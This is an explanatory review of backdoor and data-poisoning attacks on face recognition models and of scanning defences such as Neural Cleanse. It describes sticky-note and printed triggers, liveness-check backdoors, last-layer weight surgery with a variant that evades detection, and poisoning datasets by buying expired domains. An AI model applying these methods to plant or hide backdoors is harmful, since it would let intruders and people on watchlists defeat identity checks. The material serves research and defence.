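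Le Roux and colleagues also trained detectors to detect a printed pattern as a face. The insider enrols with the pattern and the intruder later shows the same one, so the extractor compares two pictures of the same pattern, which unsurprisingly match. With a wave pattern, this attack had a survival rate of 71.8%.

The survival rate is a poor measure of the danger from a backdoored liveness check. Tested alone, these checks accepted at least 99.9% of printed or replayed faces that carried the trigger. An attacker could print a photograph of someone who has enrolled normally, add the trigger and hold it up to the camera. The liveness check would accept the photograph as a live person, and a clean extractor would correctly recognise the face. This attack needs no insider and no false match between strangers, so the 1.2% in the table doesn't apply.

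*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) also presents an attack on liveness checks through poisoned training data, and describes research on the subject as notably limited. Le Roux and colleagues say they tested simple liveness checks that only sort pictures into live and fake, because they had limited access to companies' data and methods. A stronger check might stop more of these attacks.

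The researchers also ran a preliminary test with an added network that rejects low-quality pictures. It accepted 90.3% of the faces with the patch, so it did little to stop that trigger. The overall survival rate was 51.3%, compared with 19.8% without the added network. Adding a filter can't by itself let more faces through, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

### A sticky note in front of a camera

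A liveness check may flag a patch as fake partly because it was added digitally. A real object doesn't have this problem, but its appearance varies from one photograph to the next.

Le Roux and colleagues tested a backdoor in this kind of system, using a beige sticky note as the trigger. They photographed the note 20 times, held in a hand at different angles, and added cut-out copies to the training photographs of a MobileFaceNet extractor. In digital tests, the trigger worked 100% of the time. They then built a complete system with a camera and photographed ten people nine times over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs of faces per day.

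The survival rate was about 70% when both photographs came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days, a drop the researchers attribute to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant to a real break-in, because an insider would usually enrol some time before the intruder arrives. An intruder who can try repeatedly has a better chance. At 20% per attempt, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about half the time, but attempts made one after another in the same light are unlikely to be independent.

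The note also stopped working if a hand covered two or more of its sides, if someone drew a large circle on it or crossed it out, or if squeezing it made the light fall unevenly. The network had apparently learned to respond to a large beige area with clean edges.

The researchers also printed the detector triggers on white paper. The pattern that the detector mistakes for a face worked reliably, with a survival rate above 95%. The trigger for shifted landmarks was unreliable because the detector kept switching between the correct and shifted landmarks. The researchers did not calculate a survival rate for this attack, although it had the best digital result.

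### Attacking at enrolment without touching the model

The two-step attack needs something that gives different people similar embeddings, but this doesn't have to be a backdoor. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) designed a printed mask that has this effect on clean extractors. They call the method FIBA, for Facial Identity Backdoor Attack, although the attacker changes only the database of enrolled faces.

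FIBA works because recognition models rely on a small subset of facial features to tell people apart. The attacker locates those features and covers them with a pattern optimised on models the attacker can access. The insider enrols wearing the pattern, and everyone who wears it later has similar features in the same places. The attacker doesn't need access to the target system's model or photographs of the people who will wear the pattern. An earlier enrolment attack, UniID, needed the intruders' photographs, and its success rate fell almost to zero when ten people had to share one enrolled face.

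The researchers tested FIBA on six recognition models, five commercial online services and three internet-connected devices. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, including on devices with a liveness check, but these maximums don't indicate how often it would work on a typical system.

Le Roux and colleagues included the mask in their digital tests. A clean MobileFaceNet extractor wrongly matched 97.1% of pairs of different people wearing it, but the liveness check accepted only 24.9% of the masked faces, and the survival rate was 23.6%. They also trained backdoored extractors with a FIBA pattern as the trigger. Poisoning the model gave the attacker almost no advantage, since it raised the false match rate only from 97.1% to 97.9%.

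A backdoor does allow a less conspicuous trigger. A person can hold a sticky note almost anywhere, while a mask pattern covers much of the face and would be hard to explain to a guard. But the mask attack works on a clean model, so no examination of the model's weights or training data can reveal it.

### Editing the weights by hand

Enrolling with a trigger is difficult where an authority chooses the pictures. At a border, the reference picture is in a passport, and a system that looks for wanted people uses photographs from a government database. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes an attack for these settings that makes the system fail on people the attacker has chosen in advance. These people do not need to wear anything unusual at enrolment or afterwards.

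The attacker edits the last layer of a published extractor, a method called weight surgery, and posts the result online. They need some photographs of the chosen people, but no other training data and no further training. The edit can "shatter" one person, so that two photographs of them no longer match, or "merge" two people, so that their photographs match each other. Shattering could help someone on a watchlist avoid recognition, and merging could help someone pass a face check with another person's passport.

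Shattering works if the edit deletes one direction from the embedding space. Let c be a vector of length 1 that points to the centre of the person's embeddings. The edit replaces each embedding e with

e′ = e − (e·c)c

This removes what the person's photographs have in common and leaves their differences. For example, the embeddings of two photographs might each lie 25 degrees from the centre c, in directions at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity is 0.82 before the edit, a clear match, and 0 after it. Another person's embedding that lies 85 degrees from c barely changes, because the edit turns it by only 5 degrees.

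To merge two people, the edit deletes the direction from one centre to the other. Both centres then move to the point halfway between them, so the system can no longer tell the two people apart.

The attacker can do this without adding anything to the network. The last layer computes the embedding by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, so replacing W with (I − ccᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix, deletes the direction c from every embedding. The new matrix is the same size as W. Developers often retrain only the last layer of a downloaded model to adapt it, so a changed last layer would not look suspicious.

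Zehavi and colleagues tested the attack on a version of FaceNet that turns each photograph of a face into an embedding of 512 numbers. They shattered ten celebrities, one at a time, which made the system fail to match two photographs of the same celebrity 97.02% to 98.31% of the time. When they merged Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, who look nothing alike, the system accepted their photographs as the same person 98.47% of the time. In most cases, accuracy on everyone else fell by less than 0.05%.

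Several attackers can edit the same model without knowing about one another. Shattering all ten celebrities in one model lowered the success rate for each by at most 1.01%. Such a small drop fits the geometry, because ten edits delete only ten of 512 directions, and different people's directions overlap little. Backdoors planted by training are less durable, because later training on other data can erase them.

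These edits involve no trigger, so searching for one won't detect them. Testing the model on photographs of the affected people would expose an edit, but the customer doesn't know which people to test.

Zehavi and colleagues propose a way to detect their own edit, then describe a variant that evades it. A 512-number embedding normally uses all 512 directions, but after an exact deletion it uses only 511. Anyone with the weights could detect this with a standard calculation on the last weight matrix. But an attacker could shrink the direction instead of deleting it. The matrix would then still have all 512 directions, one of them unusually weak, and the customer would have to decide whether that weakness came from an attack or from ordinary training.

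## Does training on more identities make poisoning easier?

An attacker who poisons the training data has to get altered photographs into the collection, while one who edits a model's weights needs only a few photographs of the people concerned. Training collections have grown from about 1,300 people to 2 million. This growth could make poisoning easier, because nobody can check millions of photographs by hand and a classifier with more names gives the attacker more people to impersonate. It could also make poisoning harder, because the same number of altered photographs is a smaller share of a larger collection.

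### Buying photographs in a public dataset

Some face datasets are only lists of links, each labeled with a person's name, and anyone who wants the photographs has to download them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could buy a domain after its owner stopped paying for it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new pictures labeled with the original people's names.

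The researchers looked up every domain in three face datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all the lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale. The image counts in brackets are calculated from the researchers' percentages.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
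| VGG-Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% (4,400) | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% (600) | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% (190) | at least 15 |

For less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of these datasets, which is about 260 images in VGG-Face but only six in PubFig.

Carlini and colleagues counted downloads of three datasets by buying six expired domains for each and recording who requested the missing images. They included a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, which excluded most ordinary web crawlers. People were still downloading all three datasets years after their release.

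A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, so it would reveal a swapped picture. FaceScrub and PubFig provide hashes, but nearly all the download tools don't check them, and VGG-Face has none. Checking hashes would also flag photographs that a website had merely resized.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had used this attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures, but only in two collections of captioned images, not in the face datasets.

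The share of a dataset that an attacker can buy depends more on the dataset's age than on its size, because links stop working over time. But even a new dataset can contain dead links. COYO-700M, a collection of 747 million captioned images, took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought 0.1% of it for $1,000.

The same money can buy many more images in a larger dataset, even if they make up a smaller share of it. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.3 billion captioned images. That is about 230,000 images, compared with 4,400 in VGG-Face for the same amount. Whether this helps the attacker depends on whether a backdoor needs a certain number of altered images or a certain share of the dataset.

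The attacker can't change the names or add links. They can put a stranger wearing the trigger under somebody's name, which has the same effect as poison-label poisoning, but only if one of that person's image links leads to a domain the attacker owns. If the 4,400 buyable images in VGG-Face were spread evenly over its 2,622 people, the attacker would have fewer than two per person. Chen and colleagues needed 57 under one name when their trigger was a pasted-on pair of glasses. The real spread is probably uneven, since an abandoned fan site might hold many photographs of one celebrity, but buying a domain doesn't guarantee enough images under one name for a working backdoor.

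### How much poison is enough

Le Roux and colleagues measured how far the poisoning rate can fall before a backdoor stops working. They tested one extractor, MobileFaceNet, and one trigger, with the altered photographs relabeled as a single person. At β = 0.05%, or about 2,900 altered photographs in MS1MV2, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. At β = 0.01%, or about 580 photographs, it succeeded at most 4.2% of the time.

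The researchers attribute this to training in batches, here of 1,024 photographs, with the network's weights adjusted after each batch. If most batches contain no poisoned image, the network may lose its response to the trigger before the next poisoned image appears. The researchers say the attack collapses when there is less than one poisoned image per batch on average.

The reported results don't quite fit this rule. One poisoned image per batch would require β of about 0.1%, yet the attack still works almost every time at 0.05%, which averages half a poisoned image per batch. At 0.01%, the average is a tenth of an image. If the photographs are in random order, about 40% of batches contain at least one poisoned image at 0.05%, and about 10% do at 0.01%. The attack therefore stops working somewhere between these two rates, well below an average of one poisoned image per batch.

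Rarity alone can't explain the failure either. An average person in MS1MV2 has 68 photographs and so appears about once every 83 batches, yet the network still learns to recognise that person. At β = 0.01%, the trigger appears more than eight times as often.

The difference may be that an ordinary identity benefits from training on all the others. Every face in a batch trains the network to use eyes, noses and mouths, which also helps it recognise people who are not in that batch. Only the poisoned images train it to respond to the trigger, and the clean photographs weaken that response because they train the network to name people by their faces. Forgetting could still be the right explanation, but when it sets in would depend on the trigger and the rest of the data.

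An experiment by Carlini and colleagues also suggests that poisoning does not always require at least one poisoned image per batch. They trained a model that matches pictures with captions on about 400 million images, after replacing 1,000 of them with poisoned ones. With batches of 3,072, a poisoned image appeared about once in 130 batches. The attack still changed the model's answer for a chosen picture 60% of the time, but it only had to work on that picture. Similarly, Chen and colleagues needed only five copies of a mislabeled photograph to make a network memorise it. A trigger that works on any face is harder to learn than a single picture.

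Changing the batch size while keeping β the same would directly test whether forgetting between batches is the cause, but Le Roux and colleagues used batches of 1,024 for all their extractors. If forgetting is the cause, β = 0.01% should be enough with batches of 5,120, which would contain about half a poisoned image on average. The safe level of poisoning would then depend on the batch size, which people usually choose for speed.

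The experiment also can't show whether an attacker must alter more images when the dataset is larger. The dataset stayed the same size, so the number of altered images and their share fell together. If the attack depends on the share, an attacker would need to alter 21,000 images to reach 0.05% of WebFace42M. If it depends on the number, 2,900 might be enough despite the extra 36 million photographs. The forgetting explanation suggests that the share matters, provided that the batch size stays the same.

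Neither the poisoning rate nor the number of altered photographs reliably predicts whether an attack will work in another study. Chen's pasted glasses worked at a poisoning rate of about 0.01%. The attack on MobileFaceNet failed at the same rate, even with ten times as many altered photographs. Chen's classifier had only 1,283 identities, compared with 85,000 in the MobileFaceNet study, so the number of identities may be part of the reason. But the networks, triggers and loss functions also differed, and a classifier is easier to fool.

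The threshold also comes from experiments that poisoned extractors already trained to recognise faces. A model trained on poisoned data from the start might have a different threshold.

### Limiting the photographs per person

Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many identities and setting an upper limit on the number of images for each. The reasoning is simple arithmetic. If a dataset has N identities with k images each on average, and nobody may have more than c images, then one identity can make up at most this share of the dataset:

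largest share = c / (N·k)

MS1MV2 has 85,000 people with an average of 68 images each. If each name is limited to 500 images, an attacker who puts all the altered photographs under one name can alter at most 500 / (85,000 × 68), or about 0.009%, of the dataset, which is below the rate at which the attack failed. To reach 0.05%, they would need 2,900 images under that name, 43 times the average per person.

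The next table applies the same calculation to other datasets. It assumes that the 0.05% threshold holds for all of them, but evidence from one extractor is not enough to show that.

| Dataset | N | Images needed for β = 0.05% | Compared with an average person's images | Largest share of one identity with a limit of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Faces | 1,283 | 188 | 0.6 times | 0.13% |
| VGG-Face | 2,622 | 1,300 | 1.3 times | 0.04% |
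| MS1MV2 | about 85,000 | 2,900 | 43 times | 0.009% |
| WebFace42M | 2 million | 21,000 | 1,000 times | 0.001% |

The VGG-Face figure assumes that the limit cuts everybody to 500 images, so each person makes up 1/N of the dataset. A poisoned identity of the required size would look almost normal in the two small datasets, but in the two large ones it would top a list of identities sorted by size. Training on more identities therefore makes this particular attack harder, as long as someone enforces a limit.

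A clean-label attack could get around the limit, because it alters only photographs that the target already has. In their clean-label experiments, Le Roux and colleagues altered 30% of the target's photographs. For an average person, that is about 20 photographs, or 0.0003% of MS1MV2, roughly a thirtieth of the rate at which the poison-label attack failed. If so few photographs were enough, a limit of 500 would be nearly useless.

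The results don't show that more identities are enough to make clean-label poisoning work. The small patch, which has little effect on a clean extractor, also had little effect after clean-label poisoning. In tests of MobileFaceNet alone on seven standard face datasets, the patch made at most 3.5% of different-person pairs match. The wave and the mask pattern worked much better in complete systems. But a clean MobileFaceNet matches almost as many pairs with the same wave or a similar mask, so the poisoning may have contributed very little.

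An attacker who spreads the poison over many names could be a more serious problem for the limit. In the failed attempts at a master face, Le Roux and colleagues shuffled the labels of the triggered photographs. At their usual poison-label rate of 5%, each of the 85,000 people gets three or four altered images, too few for any sensible limit to catch. The researchers report that their master face models matched different people wearing the trigger up to 100% of the time, but results in complete systems varied widely. In one system, a MobileFaceNet extractor trained on shuffled labels matched 63.0% of such pairs with the mask pattern and 2.5% with the small patch.

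The experiment also used about 290,000 altered photographs, a hundred times as many as the attacker needs when all of them are labeled with one name. The test at low poisoning rates covered only that simpler case, so it did not measure how few photographs an attacker needs when they are spread across many people. That number matters for datasets distributed as links, because the images on expired domains would normally show many different people.

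### Choosing the target after training

An ordinary all-to-one backdoor has one target, which the attacker chooses before training. With a separate trigger for every identity, the attacker could choose the target after training, but this seems to require far too many altered images. If each target needs hundreds of them, they soon make up more than 10% of the dataset.

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a way to target every class with much less poisoned data. The paper uses "universal" for a backdoor that can make the model classify any input as any class, not as another name for all-to-one. The attacker can alter training images and labels but doesn't know the victim's model.

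The method gives similar classes similar triggers. The attacker runs sample images of each class through a publicly available model and reduces the resulting vectors to the 30 features that best separate the classes. Each class then gets a 30-bit code, where a bit is 1 if the class scores above the average for that feature and 0 otherwise. The trigger is this code drawn as a grid of black and white squares covering 3.8% of the picture.

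Two kinds of dog, for example, would probably share most of their bits, so an altered image labeled as one also teaches the network part of the trigger for the other. The researchers call this inter-class poison transferability. For comparison, they tested triggers with a random pattern for each class, which have no such overlap.

The experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures of objects and animals. The success rate in the table is the average over all classes.

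| Classes (N) | Training images | Altered images | β | Altered images per class | Success with coded triggers | Success with random triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1.3 million | 2,000 | 0.16% | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 3.0 million | 12,000 | 0.40% | 6 | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 5.5 million | 12,000 | 0.22% | 3 | 91.8% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 7.8 million | 12,000 | 0.15% | 2 | 47.3% | 0.02% |

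With 1,000 classes, two altered images per class were enough for an 80% success rate. Each batch contained 128 images, so a poisoned image appeared in only about one batch in five, and the trigger for any one class in about one batch in 5,000. A network could hardly learn a trigger that rare unless the other triggers reinforced it. This fits the idea that support from the rest of the data matters more than the number of poisoned images per batch.

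The random triggers either worked almost perfectly or failed. With 1,000 classes, altering 5,000 images gave a success rate of 2.1%, and altering 8,000 gave 100%. The network learned the random triggers only after about 70 passes through the data, when it began to memorise its training images. Stopping training before that point prevents the backdoor, even if the developer doesn't know about it. The network learned the coded triggers gradually along with its ordinary task, so stopping early enough to avoid them would also make the model less accurate.

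More classes did not make the attack easier. With 12,000 altered images, the success rate of the coded triggers fell by more than half between 2,000 and 6,000 classes. Some of that drop may have occurred because the dataset also grew, so the altered images made up a smaller share of it. The models with 1,000 and 6,000 classes are a better comparison, because β and the number of altered images per class are nearly the same in both. The success rate was 80.1% with 1,000 classes and 47.3% with 6,000.

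This suggests that a larger N makes the attack harder even when the poison is not diluted. Schneider and colleagues note that 30 bits are too few to tell all the classes apart even with only 1,000, and the codes become more crowded with 6,000. Longer codes would separate the classes better but would take more altered images to learn. The comparison is inexact because the model with 6,000 classes was a much deeper network and was trained for fewer passes.

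These experiments did not involve faces, and large face datasets have far fewer images per class. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, so two altered images in each would be about 0.15% of the dataset. Two altered photographs of every person would be 170,000 images in MS1MV2, or 2.9% of the dataset, and 4 million in WebFace42M, or 9.5%, since WebFace42M has only 21 photographs per person. The attack would be practical at that scale only if poisoning some identities also gave the attacker control over many others that have no altered photographs.

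Additional targets are also worth much less in an open-set system, where the people in the training set are probably not enrolled.

### From 5 people to 100

Voth and colleagues varied N in face recognition itself, but only from 5 to 100, when they turned backdoored classifiers into extractors. The next table shows how often the ArcFace extractors missed a match at a false match rate of 0.1%. The trigger was a hat, and the test photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection. A low error on triggered faces means the backdoor works well.

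| N | Error on clean faces | Error on triggered faces |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.9% | 72.8% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 47.9% |
| 25 | 66.7% | 10.2% |
| 50 | 44.5% | 17.4% |
| 75 | 39.6% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 41.0% | 26.4% |

Both errors were much lower at N = 100 than at N = 5, so learning to separate more people seems to make a network better at both ordinary recognition and responding to the trigger. But the backdoor worked best at N = 25 and was less reliable at larger N.

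Other models and triggers don't show the same pattern. In the next table, the first two rows are for LFW and digitally added sunglasses, and the others are for a second collection, WebFace, and a red square. All figures are errors on triggered faces at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Model and trigger | N = 5 | N = 25 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, sunglasses | 83.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% |
| MagFace, sunglasses | 83.3% | 88.9% | 93.1% |
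| ArcFace, red square | 86.9% | 79.5% | 34.8% |
| MagFace, red square | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.1% |

With more identities, the backdoor again worked better in ArcFace, but it hardly changed in FaceNet and worked worse in MagFace. If training on more identities made poisoning easier in general, the backdoor should have worked better in MagFace too.

N could still explain part of the disagreement with Le Roux and colleagues, whose poison-label attacks on extractors trained with 85,000 identities nearly always worked. Their extractors were far better even before poisoning. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a clean MobileFaceNet missed 7.3% of same-person pairs on IJB-B, another standard test, and the versions with poison-label backdoors missed 7.6% to 8.5%. Voth's ArcFace extractors missed about 40% even when trained on 75 or 100 identities, as expected if training on few people leaves looser clusters.

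But Voth's results stop at 100 identities, and the other study starts at 85,000. Researchers could close the gap by training one extractor design on subsets of MS1MV2, from 100 people up to all 85,000, with the same trigger and batch size. They would need to run the experiment twice, once with a fixed number of altered photographs and once with a fixed β, to separate the effect of more identities from the effect of a smaller share of altered photographs.

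## Why does scanning cost more with every added identity?

Larger training sets dilute an attacker's photographs, but they also increase the computation needed to check the finished classifier. A customer who receives only the weights has no photograph with the trigger and can't usefully guess what it looks like, because a trigger can have any shape, colour and position. Neural Cleanse, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses the model itself to work out what a trigger might look like, but only for one suspected target at a time. The customer doesn't know which identity the attacker chose, so the search has to run for all N.

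### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse relies on the fact that a backdoor makes its target much easier to impersonate than any other identity. Getting a clean model to recognize any face as one particular person takes a large change to the photograph. But if a planted trigger covers 25 pixels, changing 25 pixels is enough to make the backdoored model recognize any face as the target, while every other identity might require changing hundreds.

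The scan starts by assuming that identity t is the target. It then searches for the mask M and the pattern P that minimise

loss(t, f((1 − M)·x + M·P)) + λ·|M|

over a set of clean photographs x. Here f is the model, and the expression inside it is the earlier formula for stamping a trigger on a photograph. The loss is small when the model identifies the stamped photograph as t. The term |M| is the sum of all the mask's values, which for an opaque trigger is simply the number of pixels it covers.

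The weight λ balances the pattern's success against the mask's size. If λ were zero, the search could paste a whole photograph of t over every picture, and if λ were very large, the best mask would be empty. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep the pattern working on more than 99% of the photographs while the mask shrinks.

Each step of the search needs back-propagation, which works backwards through the network's layers to calculate how a small change to each value of M and P would affect the loss. The search then changes M and P slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. The model's weights stay the same.

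### Deciding which masks are too small

The searches produce N masks, one per identity. To find the suspicious ones, Wang and colleagues take the median of the N sizes and measure how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each identity then gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Unlike the standard deviation, the MAD hardly changes when a few sizes are extreme. The scan flags an identity if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if the median size is 100 pixels and the MAD is 15, a mask of 60 pixels has an index of 1.8 and passes, while a mask of 23 pixels has an index of 3.5 and is flagged.

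Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four of them for faces. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every matching clean one. The scan flagged the true target each time, but in two of the face models it also flagged clean identities.

| Face model | N | Size of the planted trigger | Size of the trigger found | Clean identities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
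| PubFig, white square | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0 |
| YouTube Faces, white square | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| VGG-Face, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 1 |
| VGG-Face, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0 |

The search finds a small pattern that sets off the backdoor, but this may not be the attacker's pattern. In the two VGG-Face models from Liu and colleagues, the pattern it found differed from the planted trigger in position and appearance but still worked on more than 97.5% of photographs.

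The pattern can also help repair the model. Wang and colleagues retrained the YouTube Faces model for one pass over a tenth of its training data. They added the pattern to a fifth of those photographs and kept the correct labels. The attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 6.7%. The same retraining without the pattern lowered it only to 95.1%.

Wang and colleagues argue that having more identities helps the defender, because a clean identity then requires a larger mask, so a larger planted trigger still stands out. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the YouTube Faces model, but only up to 18% in a model that recognises the ten handwritten digits. Detection doesn't depend only on trigger size, though, since the same method missed most of the backdoors that Wenger and colleagues planted with real sunglasses.

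More identities also make it harder to hide one backdoor among many. The anomaly index works only if most identities are clean, so an attacker could try to defeat it by planting separate backdoors for many identities. On YouTube Faces, Neural Cleanse could still detect the attack with 375 infected identities, or 29% of the total. The backdoors became less reliable once more than about 16% of identities had one.

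### One search per identity, or one per pair

For a universal backdoor, the scan needs one search for each identity. On YouTube Faces, each search took an average of 14.6 seconds on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, so all 1,283 took 5.2 hours. For more complicated models, such as the two based on VGG-Face, Wang and colleagues say a full scan can take up to 17 days.

VGG-Face has only twice as many identities, but its scan could take 78 times as long. The number of identities determines how many searches the scan needs, but most of the difference comes from the time per search, which rises from 14.6 seconds to as much as 560. Each search takes longer largely because the VGG-Face photographs have 19 times as many pixels and the network has 16 layers instead of 8.

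Detecting a one-to-one backdoor requires many more searches, because a search for a pattern that works on everybody can miss it. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) measured this in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, using nearly invisible triggers on models that sort small pictures into ten classes. With Neural Cleanse's standard settings, they detected all 25 models whose trigger worked on all nine other classes. When the attacker planted the trigger for a single source class, they detected only 9 of 25 models with a four-pixel trigger and 4 of 25 with a faint pattern across the whole picture.

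To find such a backdoor reliably, the defender has to search every ordered pair of source and target identities, which takes N(N − 1) searches for N identities. That is 90 for ten classes, 4,160 for the 65 people in PubFig and 1.6 million for YouTube Faces. Wang and colleagues tried the pairwise search only on the ten digits. They suggest that dividing the identities into groups could reduce the extra factor from N to log N, but they left the evaluation to future work.

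In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) timed Neural Cleanse on larger problems to compare it with their own faster method. On models that sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes, a scan for universal backdoors took about 221,000 seconds (two and a half days) per model on one Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000. A scan for label-specific backdoors ran for two weeks on one model without finishing.

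Even a model with few classes can take too long to scan. Shen and colleagues also used models from TrojAI, a programme of backdoor-detection competitions run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. About half the models in each round have a backdoor, and the competitors' software must identify them within a time limit. In the second round, the limit was 24 hours for 144 models, or ten minutes each. Neural Cleanse had not finished scanning one 23-class model from that round after 15 hours. A 23-class model has 506 ordered pairs of classes, so even at two minutes per pair the scan would take almost 17 hours.

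### Why a universal scan can also grow quadratically

Counting searches can be misleading, because one search may need many more photographs than another. Xiang and colleagues therefore count back-propagations. Suppose the defender has n clean photographs of each identity and a search takes T steps. A universal search for one target uses the photographs of all N − 1 other identities at every step. At two back-propagations per photograph, the N searches together require

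2 · n · (N − 1) · T · N

A pairwise search uses only the n photographs of one source identity at each step, but there are N(N − 1) such searches:

2 · n · T · N(N − 1)

The pairwise scan and Neural Cleanse require the same total number of back-propagations, which roughly quadruples when the number of classes doubles. With ten classes and 100 photographs of each, the total is 18,000 times the number of steps. In the experiment, the pairwise scan was faster, at 698 seconds per model compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues explain that it usually takes more steps to find one pattern that works on nine classes than one that works on a single class.

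If the defender uses a fixed number of photographs in each search, however many identities there are, the computation for a universal scan grows in proportion to N instead of quadratically. A few hundred random faces should be enough, because a universal trigger works on nearly any face. But the scan could miss a trigger that works only on a small group of people, because the sample might include hardly any of them. A fixed sample doesn't reduce the work of a pairwise scan, where each search already uses only one person's photographs.

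### From 1,000 classes to 4 million

Nobody seems to have run a full Neural Cleanse scan on a classifier with 85,000 identities, but the ImageNet timing of 221 seconds per class allows a rough estimate. The times in the next table are calculated assuming that a universal search always takes 221 seconds and a pairwise search takes one second. One second is optimistic, because the scan that was still unfinished after two weeks would have been done by then if it had averaged 1.2 seconds per pair.

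| N | Universal scan at 221 seconds per identity | Pairs | Pairwise scan at 1 second per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 2.6 days | 999,000 | 12 days |
| 2,622 (VGG-Face) | 6.7 days | 6.9 million | 80 days |
| 85,000 (MS1MV2) | about 7 months | 7.2 billion | 229 years |
| 2 million (WebFace42M) | 14 years | 4 trillion | 127,000 years |
| 4 million (WebFace260M) | 28 years | 16 trillion | 507,000 years |

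The timings from Wang and colleagues show how far off the universal estimates could be. At 221 seconds per identity, scanning YouTube Faces would take 3.3 days, but the actual scan took 5.2 hours. Scanning VGG-Face would take 6.7 days, but the reported maximum was 17 days. If every search took 14.6 seconds, as on YouTube Faces, a scan of 85,000 identities would take two weeks and a scan of 4 million nearly two years. At 560 seconds per search, the slowest rate on VGG-Face, the same scans would take 18 months and 71 years.

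Image size is one reason for the spread. The ImageNet and VGG-Face networks take much larger pictures than the DeepID network used for YouTube Faces. Many modern face models take pictures of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the area of VGG-Face's, which should make each search faster. Newer graphics cards would also speed up the searches. Shen and colleagues stopped each search early once it met a set condition, so a different condition would give a different time.

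The estimate could be too low because it assumes that the number of photographs per search stays fixed. It also ignores the classifier's last layer, which computes a score for every identity at every step. With 4 million identities, that layer has 2 billion weights, which may slow every search considerably.

The searches are independent, so a defender can run them in parallel. A thousand graphics cards would reduce 28 years to about ten days, although the total computing time would be the same. If a card cost one dollar an hour, a universal scan would cost about $5,200 for 85,000 identities and $246,000 for 4 million. A large company with good reason to suspect a model could afford either scan, but a customer who wants to check every downloaded model could not. Parallel computing helps much less with the pairwise scan. Even at one second per pair, a thousand cards would need nearly three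 months for 85,000 identities and more than 500 years for 4 million.

### More identities, more false alarms

A scan that tests thousands of identities will find some unusually small masks by chance. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If mask sizes were normally distributed, a threshold of 2 would flag about 29 of 1,283 clean identities, 60 of 2,622 and 1,900 of 85,000.

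The results on YouTube Faces only partly fit this. The scan flagged 23 clean identities in the backdoored model, close to the expected 29, but none in the clean model. If mask sizes were normally distributed, the scan would almost certainly flag some identities in a clean model. A mask can't be smaller than zero, so the distribution may well have a short tail at the small end. Planting the backdoor may also have made some other identities easier to imitate, but one model of each kind isn't enough to tell.

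The scan flagged one clean identity in one of the two backdoored VGG-Face models and none in the other, far fewer than 60. But the scan used a shortcut that ends most searches early. On YouTube Faces, the same shortcut reduced false alarms from 23 to 9, so a full scan of the VGG-Face models might have flagged more.

Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 3 as a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is infected. This would be reasonable for a single identity chosen in advance, but the scan picks the most extreme of N identities. If the sizes were normally distributed, at least one of 1,283 clean identities would have an index above 3 about 82% of the time. The backdoored YouTube Faces model had an index of 3.9, and an index at least that high would still occur by chance in about 6% of clean models. The actual false alarm rate could be much lower, since none of the clean models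 in the experiment reached 2.

Xiang and colleagues correct for the number of tests. They take the smallest change found for any pair and calculate how likely it is that a clean model would contain one at least as small:

p = 1 − G^(N(N − 1))

Here G is the probability that a single clean pair needs a larger change than this one. The scan reports a backdoor if p is below 5%. Suppose only one clean pair in 1,000 needs a change this small. With ten classes there are 90 pairs and p is 8.6%, so the scan doesn't report a backdoor. With 2,622 identities, the scan would report one only if the change were so small that only about one clean pair in 130 million would need it.

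To estimate G, the researchers fit a curve to the results for the model's own pairs, leaving out the N − 1 most suspicious ones in case they belong to a backdoor. In their experiments, the corrected test raised no false alarms on 25 clean models and found at least 92% of the backdoored models in each group. When the fit included the suspicious pairs, the test found only about half of the backdoored models. Neural Cleanse, with its standard settings, wrongly flagged 4 of the 25 clean models, or 16%. With ten normally distributed sizes, chance alone would produce a false alarm rate of about 21%.

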